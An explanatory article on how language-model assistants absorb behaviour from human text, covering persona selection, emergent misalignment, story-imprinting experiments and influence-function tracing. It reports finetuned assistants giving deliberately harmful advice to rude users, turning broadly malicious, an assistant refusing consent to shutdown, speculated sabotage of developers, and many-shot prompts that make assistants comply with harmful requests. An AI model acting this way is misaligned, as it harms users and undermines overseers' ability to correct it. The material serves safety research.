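# Which human behaviours and social norms matter most for AI systems that learn from human conduct

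## How AI systems learn from human conduct, and what "matter most" means

An AI language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers give it a very large collection of documents, most of them by human authors, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it becomes good at guessing how each document continues, rather than writing rules for what it should say. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT began this way, so the written record of how people argue, apologise, look after children and break promises is among the first material they learned from. Which parts of that record shape an assistant's behaviour depends on how the training works and on what "learning from" people means.

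### From text predictor to assistant

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible token. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers, compares the result to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. The comparison is fair, though people can easily underrate what good autocompletion requires.

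Suppose a story runs: "He had forgotten her birthday for the second year. When he came in at nine with flowers from the petrol station, she looked at them and said". Almost anything could follow grammatically. She might say "Thank you, they're lovely", but it would sound cold to a reader, who would then expect the man to apologise or start explaining about the traffic. The quarrel will probably get worse if he says he is sorry she feels that way, but it may end if he says he forgot and has no excuse. A program that gives sensible probabilities to these continuations must contain, in some form, information about what people resent and what eases their resentment.

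*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the argument in general terms. Andreas treats a body of text as the output of many people, each of whom has beliefs and desires and writes with the intention of communicating something. A model receives only the text, but what a person writes next depends on their beliefs, desires and intentions, so a model that predicts well will tend to encode approximations of them. His example is an encyclopedia whose articles are each written by a different contributor, and whose contributors hold incompatible beliefs. Each article is usually consistent even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself, so the way to predict the second half of an article is to infer from the first half what sort of author is writing. Andreas keeps the claim modest, noting that these representations are partial and that the models of 2022 often failed to stay coherent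 within a paragraph.

Many developers then add midtraining, a later and smaller stage of the same text prediction on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with data from the general collection. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe its use for strengthening skills such as mathematics, coding and the handling of long documents. Developers can also use this stage to train on stories about good conduct.

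Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any document, including the transcript of a conversation. This is enough to make a crude assistant without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the long essay behind Anthropic's short account, describes an early method that places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the model continues in the same way. Post-training shapes the assistant more thoroughly. Developers train the model on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The result is the assistant character, the helpful persona that users meet.

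*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of data used at each stage of training a small research model. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens and midtraining used 50 billion. Post-training began with about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than one per cent of the text before them, and then used 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. These proportions are a poor guide to commercial assistants, since Anthropic reports that the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025.

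Human influence can enter at any of these stages, and in different forms. A novel about a family feud describes how people behave, while a news article about a chatbot that misled its testers describes how AI systems behave. A reward for polite answers acts on the assistant's behaviour directly, and people's only role is to judge which answers deserve it. An assistant that stays calm when a user insults it might have learned to do so from text about patient people, text about patient machines, or many rewarded replies, and its reply would look the same in each case.

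### Copying what people do, or working out why

Roboticists have a better-defined version of the problem, because their learners watch a known expert do a known task. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), divides imitation learning into two approaches. Both start from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions by fitting a function π(x) = u that maps each situation x to the action u the expert took there. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's aims by estimating a reward function R(x, u), which scores how desirable each action is in each situation. It then searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total reward over time.

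A car joining a busy motorway shows the difference. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this case, and note that recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already exist. A learner that clones those drivers will brake where they braked. A learner that infers their aims might write the reward as a weighted sum,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁ measures the gap to the nearest car, φ₂ measures how closely the car matches the speed of the traffic, and the weights w say how much a typical driver cares about each. The learner's job is to find the weights. Now make the road wet. The copied braking points are wrong, while the preference for a safe gap still holds and still tells the car something useful. This is the main argument for inferring goals: they survive a change of circumstances better than actions do. Cloning suffers in any case from what the textbook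 calls covariate shift, meaning that the learner may end up in situations that no demonstration covered.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, says the key issue in inferring goals is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since it makes every action as good as any other. Similarly, when someone hands in a lost wallet at a shop, an observer cannot tell whether the motive was honesty, the hope of a reward, or the shop assistant looking on. These motives would lead to different behaviour only if the shop were empty and the wallet had no name in it. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but they offered this as a heuristic, and it does not prove what the demonstrator wanted.

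Pretraining has the form of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and nobody supplies a reward function. But if Andreas is right, a system that clones text well also infers writers' goals to some extent, because knowing what a writer wants helps predict what the writer will say. Those goals belong to the writer, and predicting text doesn't require the system to adopt them. Gammelli and colleagues tell designers to decide who the expert is and which parts of the expert's behaviour deserve imitation. In pretraining, however, the "expert" is nearly everyone who has published anything, including swindlers, and apart from some filtering of the data, developers leave the question of what deserves imitation to later stages.

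### Three meanings of "model"

The word "model" makes this topic harder to discuss because it has several meanings. It can refer to the AI system itself. To model a behaviour can mean to represent it, as a weather model represents a storm, or to imitate it, as an apprentice models her joints on her teacher's. Psychologists also use the word for setting an example. In a University of Washington account of AI agents that learned altruism from a cooking game, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff says that parents "model sharing and caring".

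An AI system can represent a behaviour without imitating it. Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for a scene in which an embezzler talks an auditor out of checking a particular account. The assistant writes a convincing liar, who guesses what the auditor already suspects, admits something small and embarrassing to seem candid, and claims no more than he must. The novelist then asks whether the plot works, and the assistant says it doesn't, because any auditor would have had the bank statements by chapter three. The assistant has represented deceit in some detail while being honest with the novelist, even though its answer was unwelcome.

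Marks and colleagues draw a related distinction between an author and the characters the author writes. People who write murder mysteries are not usually murderers. The distinction does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system must be able to represent lies both to write a dishonest character and to lie competently itself. It also needs this ability to spot a fraudulent email for a user, which is one reason to hesitate before removing every liar from the training data.

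Whether a model imitates a behaviour it can represent seems to depend on what the training implies about whoever performs the behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. The visible behaviour may be nearly identical. A character in a story sets an example, in Meltzoff's sense, only if the assistant character takes on its traits, an effect called story imprinting.

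### What people do and what they write down

AI systems cannot copy or infer anything from conduct that nobody recorded, and the written record is an unrepresentative sample of human life. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* uses video recordings of everyday life in eight cultures on five continents to study requests for small, immediate help, such as passing a utensil. People make these requests very often and mostly get the help they ask for, and those who decline normally give a reason. Most kindness, like this, is too ordinary for people to write about. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes this general pattern, called reporting bias. Writers take likely events for granted and discuss unusual ones at length, so the number of times text describes an event is an unreliable guide to how often it happens.

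News coverage can be heavily distorted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together caused a very small share of the deaths but received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but made much the same choices, which suggests that the distortion comes more from what counts as news than from political slant. A murder is a new event with a named victim, whereas heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the headline would be the same each day. Readers also want to read about murder,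 as the popularity of crime drama and true-crime podcasts shows. Fiction has an additional reason to favour conflict, since it is hard to build a plot without it.

This evidence has limits, because the figures describe three news outlets, whereas a pretraining collection also holds manuals, recipes, court judgments and a great many forum posts. Writing can also be a form of conduct. A stranger who explains on a forum how to bleed a radiator is being helpful, whatever the post is about, so routine kindness may be fairly common in what writers do even where they rarely describe it. Larger models may also correct for part of the bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. It is doubtful that this carries over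 to conduct, because enough text will eventually reveal a banana's usual colour, but how often neighbours help each other is much harder to infer from text.

### Four tests of importance

A behaviour could "matter" because it is common in the training data, because an assistant does it, or because it does damage. A behaviour often matters in one of these senses but not another, so each sense needs its own name. The four tests that follow are this reference's working criteria; the field has no agreed set.

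Presence is how common the behaviour is in the training data, which may differ widely from how common it is in life, as the newspapers show. Transfer is how strongly the assistant adopts the behaviour. Consequence is how much harm or good the behaviour does when an assistant does it. Persistence is whether the behaviour remains after later training.

The tests can't be added into a single score, because a behaviour that never transfers is harmless however many novels contain it, while one that transfers readily may matter even if few documents show it. The tests also differ in difficulty. Researchers can estimate presence by counting examples, but to measure transfer they must change the training data and observe what happens, or use influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training document had more or less weight. Persistence depends on what post-training has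 to work with and on how much post-training there is. Tice and colleagues call the first of these the alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona. If the amount of post-training keeps growing, human text could come to matter less than it does now.

Revenge, for example, surely has a high presence in human writing. It drives *Hamlet*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and many westerns, and it is common in long forum quarrels. Its transfer to assistants looks low, at least in ordinary conversation. A user who insults an assistant usually gets a civil reply, and seldom has reason to suspect that the assistant has deliberately given a wrong answer in retaliation. This everyday experience is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that counting revenge plots would be a poor way to predict how assistants behave.

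The consequence depends on what the assistant can do. A sarcastic remark does little harm, but retaliation by a system with access to a company's servers could do a great deal. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model that portrays the assistant as a character people have mistreated may also portray it as resentful, even to the point of sabotaging the developer. They infer this from their theory and offer no observed case. Persistence is the hardest of the four to judge here, because post-training rewards good manners in conversation, but a grudge could also show in other settings. An assistant that works alone for hours and learns halfway through that its operator plans to replace it is in a setting that those conversations may never have covered. Revenge might therefore deserve attention even if almost no user ever encounters it, mainly because of the harm it could do in unfamiliar settings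 and much less because literature contains many avengers.

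## Whose behaviour an AI assistant copies

Fiction has many characters who take revenge, but AI assistants seldom behave like them, so a model evidently does not imitate everyone it reads about. One explanation is that the assistant is one of many characters a model can portray, and that the model mostly does what that character would do. If so, how much an act in the training data influences the assistant should depend on who performs it. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training models on thousands of short stories about people.

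### One character out of many

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A woman who writes formally to her bank and rudely to her brother still has one persona if her values stay the same. If Andreas is right that predicting text well means inferring its author, pretraining should produce a system that can portray every kind of person.

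Marks and colleagues build on this idea in what they call the persona selection model, where "model" means a theory. Pretraining leaves the system with a range of characters that the assistant might turn out to be, each with some probability: a helpful one, a rude one, a manipulative one. Post-training then supplies evidence about which it is. If a training example pairs a request x with a response y, the characters who would plausibly answer that way gain probability and the rest lose it. As a formula this is close to Bayes' rule,

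P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of character c before the example and P(y | x, c) is how likely that character would be to give the response.

A spread of possible characters remains after training, and the conversation can shift it, so "selection" slightly overstates the result. A user who fills a prompt with dozens of examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can sometimes get the real assistant to obey too. Marks and colleagues interpret those examples as overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the related worry that post-training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could give it values that nobody intended.

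Some odd slips support the account. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about what "our ancestors" ate. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see what reward could have taught the model to describe these clothes, but it may have been imitating shopkeepers in stories.

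Studies of the models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite work that located the assistant close to helpful human professionals in a space of characters, along a direction that already existed in the base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for individual traits from unfinished base models and added them to the finished assistants, where they still strengthened those traits. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. The experiment does not fully support this, since the earlier directions may still work even if post-training has added new ones. Marks and colleagues report that a small share of internal features appear only after post-training, and warn that current methods may be better at finding the inherited ones.

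### A whole character from one bad habit

Finetuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples, gives a more direct test. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues finetuned a well-behaved assistant to write code with undisclosed security holes. Evans told Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the model became deceptive and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and might even praise the Nazis. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

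An example with invented numbers shows why the persona account predicts that finetuning on insecure code can make an assistant broadly malicious. Suppose that before finetuning the assistant has a 98.9% probability of being a reliable helper, a 1% probability of being generally malicious, and a 0.1% probability of being a narrow saboteur, who sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind. Suppose also that the reliable helper leaves a security hole in one answer in a thousand, and the other two characters do so in half their answers. After one insecure example, the probability of the malicious character rises to 77%. After two, it is 91%, the narrow saboteur is at 9%, and the reliable helper is close to zero. Further insecure examples can't change the ten-to-one ratio between the malicious character and the narrow saboteur, because both predict the code equally well. That ratio comes from their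 starting probabilities, which depend on pretraining text, where people who sabotage Python code but are otherwise kind are presumably rare. Evans makes the same argument without numbers, though he adds that his team has no full explanation and that neural networks are quite capable of learning narrow habits.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code had hardly changed, but it no longer suggested that its author meant harm.

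*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts this "inference" explanation with a more mechanical one, in which finetuning strengthens whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of those happen to affect other behaviour too. The paper identifies a small group of directions that are present before finetuning and that four unrelated kinds of training data share. Removing them from the model's internal signal throughout finetuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been finetuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates, however, left the rate at 26.6%. This last result seems to count against the mechanical explanation, because an accidental by-product of finetuning would be expected to enter through the weight updates.

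There is also some evidence that the bad characters come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four openly available models before and after misaligned finetuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant weakened. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that caused the misbehaviour, and repeatedly found narratives about villains, domination and the wish to do harm. This does not establish that a model trained without those documents would lack the features.

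Evans's team further strengthened the case for inference by finetuning a model on 90 harmless facts about one man's tastes and life, such as his favourite soup and composer. Many people like Wagner, but only Adolf Hitler fitted all 90 facts. The finetuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had kept out of the data. The data contained no bad conduct to copy, so the model must have combined the facts with what it had learned in pretraining.

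The assistant may show the inferred character only in some contexts. The team also finetuned a model on examples in which the assistant gave ordinary recipes for meat and poisonous ones for fish. When a user wanted to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A distribution of characters that shifts with context can explain this. But a theory that allows for both an assistant that is malicious everywhere and one that is malicious only on topics related to the sea predicts less than it first appears to. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) likewise notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

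### The insulted helper

In the insecure-code experiments, the assistant itself writes the bad code, so the training bears directly on its character. But most of the behaviour in training data is that of someone other than the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from Evans's research group Truthful AI, examines whether an assistant picks up traits from stories in which every character is human and nobody mentions AI.

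Language models wrote the stories in two steps, first a dialogue between two people and then the narration around it. In a typical story, someone asks a knowledgeable acquaintance about a trip or a household project. Most stories stay polite to the end. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on sets of 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were sabotage stories.

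To test the result, they had a second AI system play the user in five-turn conversations on twelve new subjects, including insulin doses, mortgage payments and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. The user was polite in half the conversations and swore at the assistant in the rest. There were 720 conversations for each model in each condition, and a separate AI judge marked the transcripts for harmful advice.

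When 100 sabotage stories made up 1.7% of the data, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The rate with rude users was 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for a model finetuned only on polite stories. When only confident, severe harm was counted, the rate with rude users was 9.1% with 100 sabotage stories and 27.5% with 2,000. Kimi-K2.6, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern at higher rates on the first measure, with 18.6% for 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% for 2,000.

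An assistant that gives an angry user bad advice might only be backing down, because it takes the insult as a rejection of its earlier advice. The researchers saw the original Kimi model do this, so they wrote a second test in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. For example, a parent mentions an eight-month-old son, asks what pad thai is like, and then asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. (Honey can give infants botulism.) After an insult, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. The model trained on 100 stories stayed near zero, so its 16% in the first test may include some backing down. Kimi's rates in the second test, from 3.2% to 21.5%, are therefore better evidence that 100 stories can produce actual sabotage. But one of the four scenarios is doubtful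 even for Kimi, because a Kimi model trained only on polite stories failed it 12.6% of the time.

It does not take much text, then, to raise the transfer of revenge when the avenger is an otherwise helpful adviser.

A second experiment used a preference that the characters never state. The helpers in these stories give correct, courteous advice about spreadsheets or troubles such as bereavement. Only the narration hints at how they feel. For example, a helper's fingers pause over the keys, or reach the keyboard before she has looked away from her colleague. Two AI judges screened the stories, and the researchers discarded any in which the narrator named the preference outright. They then finetuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind and had it choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task.

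| Stories used in finetuning | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No story mentioned the puzzles or the comforting books, so the last column suggests that the assistant learned something broader than a view about spreadsheets. A version with Latin and botany gave a similar result, with the choice of Latin rising from 36% to 81% or falling to 22%. The results for GPT-4.1 were less clear, because stories with neutral narration also moved it substantially away from spreadsheets. The researchers did not find out why.

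### Bees, crows and resemblance

Both experiments used helpful characters, so it was unclear whether an unhelpful one would have had the same influence. To test this, the researchers put both kinds of character into one training set of 8,000 stories. In 4,000 of them the helper is polite and useful, and in the other 4,000 the helper has an unhelpful trait, such as being dismissive. Each kind of helper has a quirk that appears when somebody tells them not to do something: the useful helper starts talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows. Half of the stories of each kind contain this trigger. A second training set swaps the animals, in case bees are easier to learn.

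The finetuned assistant (Kimi-K2.6 again) picked up the useful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The useful character also had more influence than a sarcastic helper or one who gave subtly bad advice. Role had a smaller effect. When the other character was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it, the assistant picked up the useful character's animal in roughly 30% of conversations and the other's in roughly 20%. The paper calls this tendency of a persona to take up traits more readily from characters who resemble it the affinity effect.

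Another possible explanation is that polite characters are easier to learn from, regardless of who is learning. To test this, the researchers used a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) to tell the finetuned model to be dismissive, and it switched to the dismissive character's animal. So the model had learned both quirks, and which one appeared depended on the character it was playing. The switch was clear for dismissive and sarcastic prompts. Prompts for a saboteur or a conversational equal had weaker effects and mostly suppressed the useful character's animal.

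The effect also appears without post-training. DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model with no assistant character, learned from the same stories. The researchers then gave it sample conversations featuring either a helpful AI assistant or a bored, dismissive man called Fred. The assistant adopted the quirks of useful characters, while Fred leaned towards the quirks of dismissive and sarcastic ones.

Another experiment increased the assistant's resemblance to one helper in the stories step by step. This helper is sarcastic, answers in numbered lists and ends every reply with a sentence in French. The more of these features a system prompt gave the assistant, the further it generally moved towards that helper's animal. Two features were enough to put that animal ahead, even when they were the French and the lists and the prompt forbade sarcasm. Resemblance in this sense evidently includes formatting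 habits, so it is not the same as moral similarity.

The strangest result came from a comparison in which the two kinds of helper differed only in the university named on a mug, sweatshirt or diploma. One group had elite universities such as Yale, Cambridge and MIT, and the other had universities such as Wichita State and Middle Tennessee State. The researchers generated the stories with a blank and filled in the name afterwards, so the story-writing model could not give the elite helpers more flattering details. When the user said they were confused, GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%.

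This gap of 28 percentage points was the largest of six comparisons. All six pointed in the same direction, but the gap was 3 points with dolphins and elephants in place of otters and octopuses and equally detailed narration. Kimi-K2.6 gave 44.7% against 13.0% under one training setting, but there was no clear difference with a faster learning rate (26.5% against 23.3%). The effect is probably real, but its size depends on details that nobody has explained.

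University names also affected opinions. In one set of stories, characters linked to elite universities argued for giving priority to future generations and the others argued for helping people alive today, while a second set reversed the sides. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of open-ended answers after finetuning on the first set and 21.1% after the second, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. When choosing between imaginary charities, it favoured future generations 71.8% of the time after the first set and 44.8% after the second, compared with 69.2% after random assignment and 16.3% without any finetuning. Finetuning on either set of debates evidently changed the charity choices more than which side the elite characters took.

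The university results cannot count as further proof that resemblance decides influence, because *Story Imprinting* infers the assistant's resemblance to a Yale graduate from the influence itself. The helpfulness results avoid this circularity, since the researchers knew in advance that the assistant was helpful and could predict which character would influence it most. In the university results, the assistant might instead be deferring to prestige. The paper cites earlier work in which a source's credibility made little difference to what models came to believe, but notes that the set-up was different. An independent measure of closeness, perhaps from the models' internal activity, would help to settle this.

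In preliminary trials, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people, so it seems to matter little whether a character is an AI like the assistant.

### How far the results reach

Repeated word patterns can't explain all of these results. If a model had only learned that "crow" often comes shortly after "don't", it would repeat the pattern anywhere, and it wouldn't switch animals when a system prompt changed the assistant's manner. Word patterns also can't explain the sabotage, where the insults and the bad advice use different words each time, or the spreadsheets, where the characters never express the preference that the assistant later states.

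A subtler version of the objection still holds, and *Story Imprinting* accepts it. Finetuning teaches the model to produce a behaviour when it is in the internal state that follows a trigger in a story. If the same trigger in a conversation puts the model in a similar enough state, it produces the behaviour there too. This is still pattern-matching, but the model is matching its representation of the situation, including who is present and how they have behaved so far. This would explain the affinity effect without assuming that the assistant has a self-image, because a polite adviser in a story set in a kitchen puts the model into a similar state to a polite adviser in a chat window.

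The training format is a more serious difficulty. In most of the experiments, a user requests a story and the assistant writes it, so the text about people is also an example of the assistant's own output. The base model experiment avoided this by using plain stories with no conversation format, and the affinity effect still appeared. But the transfer weakened substantially when the researchers mixed those stories with text similar to ordinary pretraining data. In the other models, some simple quirks survived mixing with ordinary conversations.

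The scale also differs from real training. A rival-character set holds about 5.5 million tokens, and half of its stories repeat one of two quirks, so it is more repetitive than a library of novels would be. The researchers also finetuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi after their post-training, which reverses the usual order. The experiments therefore measure transfer but provide little evidence about whether the effects would persist through post-training.

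When an assistant mentions bees or crows, the source is clear because nothing else in its training would make it bring them up. But this is an easy case, since post-training has presumably never penalized an assistant for mentioning bees, while it has heavily penalized harmful advice. The sabotage experiment matters more here because it planted a trait that directly conflicts with what post-training rewards.

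*Story Imprinting* also says that its results may conflict with the persona selection account. Stories about other people are not direct evidence of who the assistant is. No character from pretraining goes on about crows when told not to do something, so selecting among existing characters could hardly produce such an assistant. A defender could reply that the assistant did write the stories, or that the stories changed the model's idea of what helpful people are like, and so changed the assistant, who is one of them. The second reply is plausible, but it alters the theory, because training text could then keep changing a character after post-training had selected it. Marks and colleagues don't rule this out, and they say their theory may be incomplete.

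### The same act by different people

On either account, it matters who performs an act. A swindler in a novel who lies to a widow is unlike an assistant in almost every respect. A kind and able doctor who hides a diagnosis to avoid upsetting her patient is much more like one, so her lie may influence an assistant more, even though readers would forgive it sooner. The same would apply to a usually patient expert on a forum who turns condescending when contradicted. This remains an extrapolation, because no experiment has tested these cases or varied competence separately from helpfulness or status.

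Measures of how common a behaviour is in the training data should therefore count how often it appears among people who resemble the assistant, such as advisers, teachers, nurses and colleagues who know the answer. By that measure, the many murderers in the newspapers matter less than they would in a raw count, and small professional vices matter more. The same applies to good conduct. *Story Imprinting* suggests that aligned behaviour may have less effect when a character unlike the assistant displays it, which is a reason to care about who does the right thing in a training story as well as what they do.

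An assistant can still copy villains. The finetuned models had learned the dismissive character's quirk as well as the useful character's, and a single instruction was enough to make them display it. Narrow training on bad code can also make the assistant more like characters it normally has little in common with. The assistant seems to copy villains mainly after something such as an instruction or further training has made it more like them, but it can pick up the lapses of a decent, capable person without that.

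## Measuring the influence of human text on behaviour

Researchers can connect human text to a model's behaviour in two ways. They can work backwards from something the model has written to the documents that made it likely, a method known as training data attribution. Or they can change the documents, train again and compare the resulting models, as *Story Imprinting* does. Working backwards suits a model already trained on billions of documents, because retraining it once for each document is infeasible. Changing the text gives firmer evidence about causes, but usually on a much smaller scale.

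### Working backwards from an output

Suppose a developer trained a model twice, with and without one story about a lifeboat, and compared the replies. An influence function estimates that difference from a single trained model. The formula, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it, is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

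Here z is the document, and θ* is the model's parameters, its internal numbers at the end of training. L(z, θ*) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z, and the gradient ∇L(z, θ*) lists how that loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The behaviour of interest, f, has to be a number, such as the logarithm of the probability of a particular reply, and ∇f(θ*) lists how it would change with each parameter. The superscript T turns that list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over all the documents curves around θ*. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimate in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters. Multiplying the result by 1/N gives the predicted effect of adding one more copy of z to a collection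 of N documents.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the formula. Each document is a number x, which is 1 for a story in which somebody returns a favour and 0 for a story in which nobody does, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². Fitting the model to the documents 0, 0, 0 and 1 gives their average, θ* = 0.25. The formula can then estimate the effect of duplicating the last document. The gradient of that document's loss is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, the Hessian is 1, and the behaviour measured is θ itself, so ∇f is also 1. The influence is therefore 0.75. Multiplying it by 1/4 gives a predicted rise of 0.1875, to 0.4375. Refitting the model to 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 gives an actual value of 0.40.

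The prediction is too high because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from the starting point, while the extra document's effect weakens as θ moves towards 1. With N documents, the predicted change is too large by a fraction 1/N, which is 25% here but negligible when one document is added to a million. The error returns when the change is large. For example, if a quarter of the documents in a set of a million are about returned favours and all of them are duplicated, the formula again predicts 0.4375 and refitting again gives 0.40. Asking what an assistant would be like if people had written much less about revenge also involves a large change, so adding up the influence of single documents could give a poor answer even in a model this simple.

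Real networks add worse problems because they have no unique best setting of the parameters, and developers stop training before the model reaches one. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly. They instead treat the formula as an estimate of how the model would respond to a document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. The formula would therefore probably miss large reorganisations during training. This matters especially for character, because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* finds that directions for personal traits appear very early in pretraining, long before the model reaches the final parameters used in the formula.

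### What the traced documents were

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to research models with up to 52 billion parameters, approximating H to make the calculation feasible. In one case, an experimenter had told an early AI assistant that the experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers searched at least ten million passages of pretraining text for those that made this answer more likely.

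In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. One concerned Anglican bishops in the American colonies. In the largest model, the passages came mostly from science fiction about lifelike machines. The highest-ranked was a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal, from Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* novels, seems lonely and asks why the crew can't stay. The next had no AI in it and described a man who collapses from thirst in the desert and tries to face a snake with some dignity. The researchers consider this second passage a striking example of a model transferring a survival instinct from a human to an AI.

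It is also only one passage. When the assistant role-played a machine bent on making paperclips, or described its goal as becoming superintelligent, the top passages were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. The tracing is therefore better evidence that text about AI systems influences behaviour than that text about people does. But the top passages may not be representative. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of a reply by about 2.7, and values above 0.1 were rare, so each reply drew on a great many documents. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. Thousands of ordinary scenes of people trying to stay alive could each have contributed a little without appearing in the top ten.

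The calculation also covered only base models, and these were smaller than the one behind the assistant. It can help explain why a base model could already produce a refusal to be shut down before post-training, but not why the assistant gave that reply.

The researchers also found that a training passage had much more influence when its wording followed the same order as the test. "The first President was George Washington" taught the model to supply Washington's name, while a sentence that began with his name did little. News reports often put the outcome first, saying that a man attacked his neighbour and explaining only later that they had quarrelled over a hedge. If the same rule holds for behaviour, such a report would teach a model less about how people react to provocation than a novel that tells the quarrel in order. The researchers did not test this, and they allow that full training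 may overcome the effect even though their formula doesn't register it.

### From facts to values

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire pretraining collection of an 8-billion-parameter model for influential passages. The collection held 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores it, so a new query only has to be compared with the stored gradients. They also checked the results by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed.

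The queries were about facts, such as the country in which a college is located. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer. Many influential passages did not contain the fact. Some only reinforced what type of answer usually follows such a question, or how common a name is. By analogy, an assistant might learn honesty from documents that don't recommend it, such as repair manuals that note when a fault has no known fix. The analogy could fail, though, because honesty can take many forms, unlike the location of a college.

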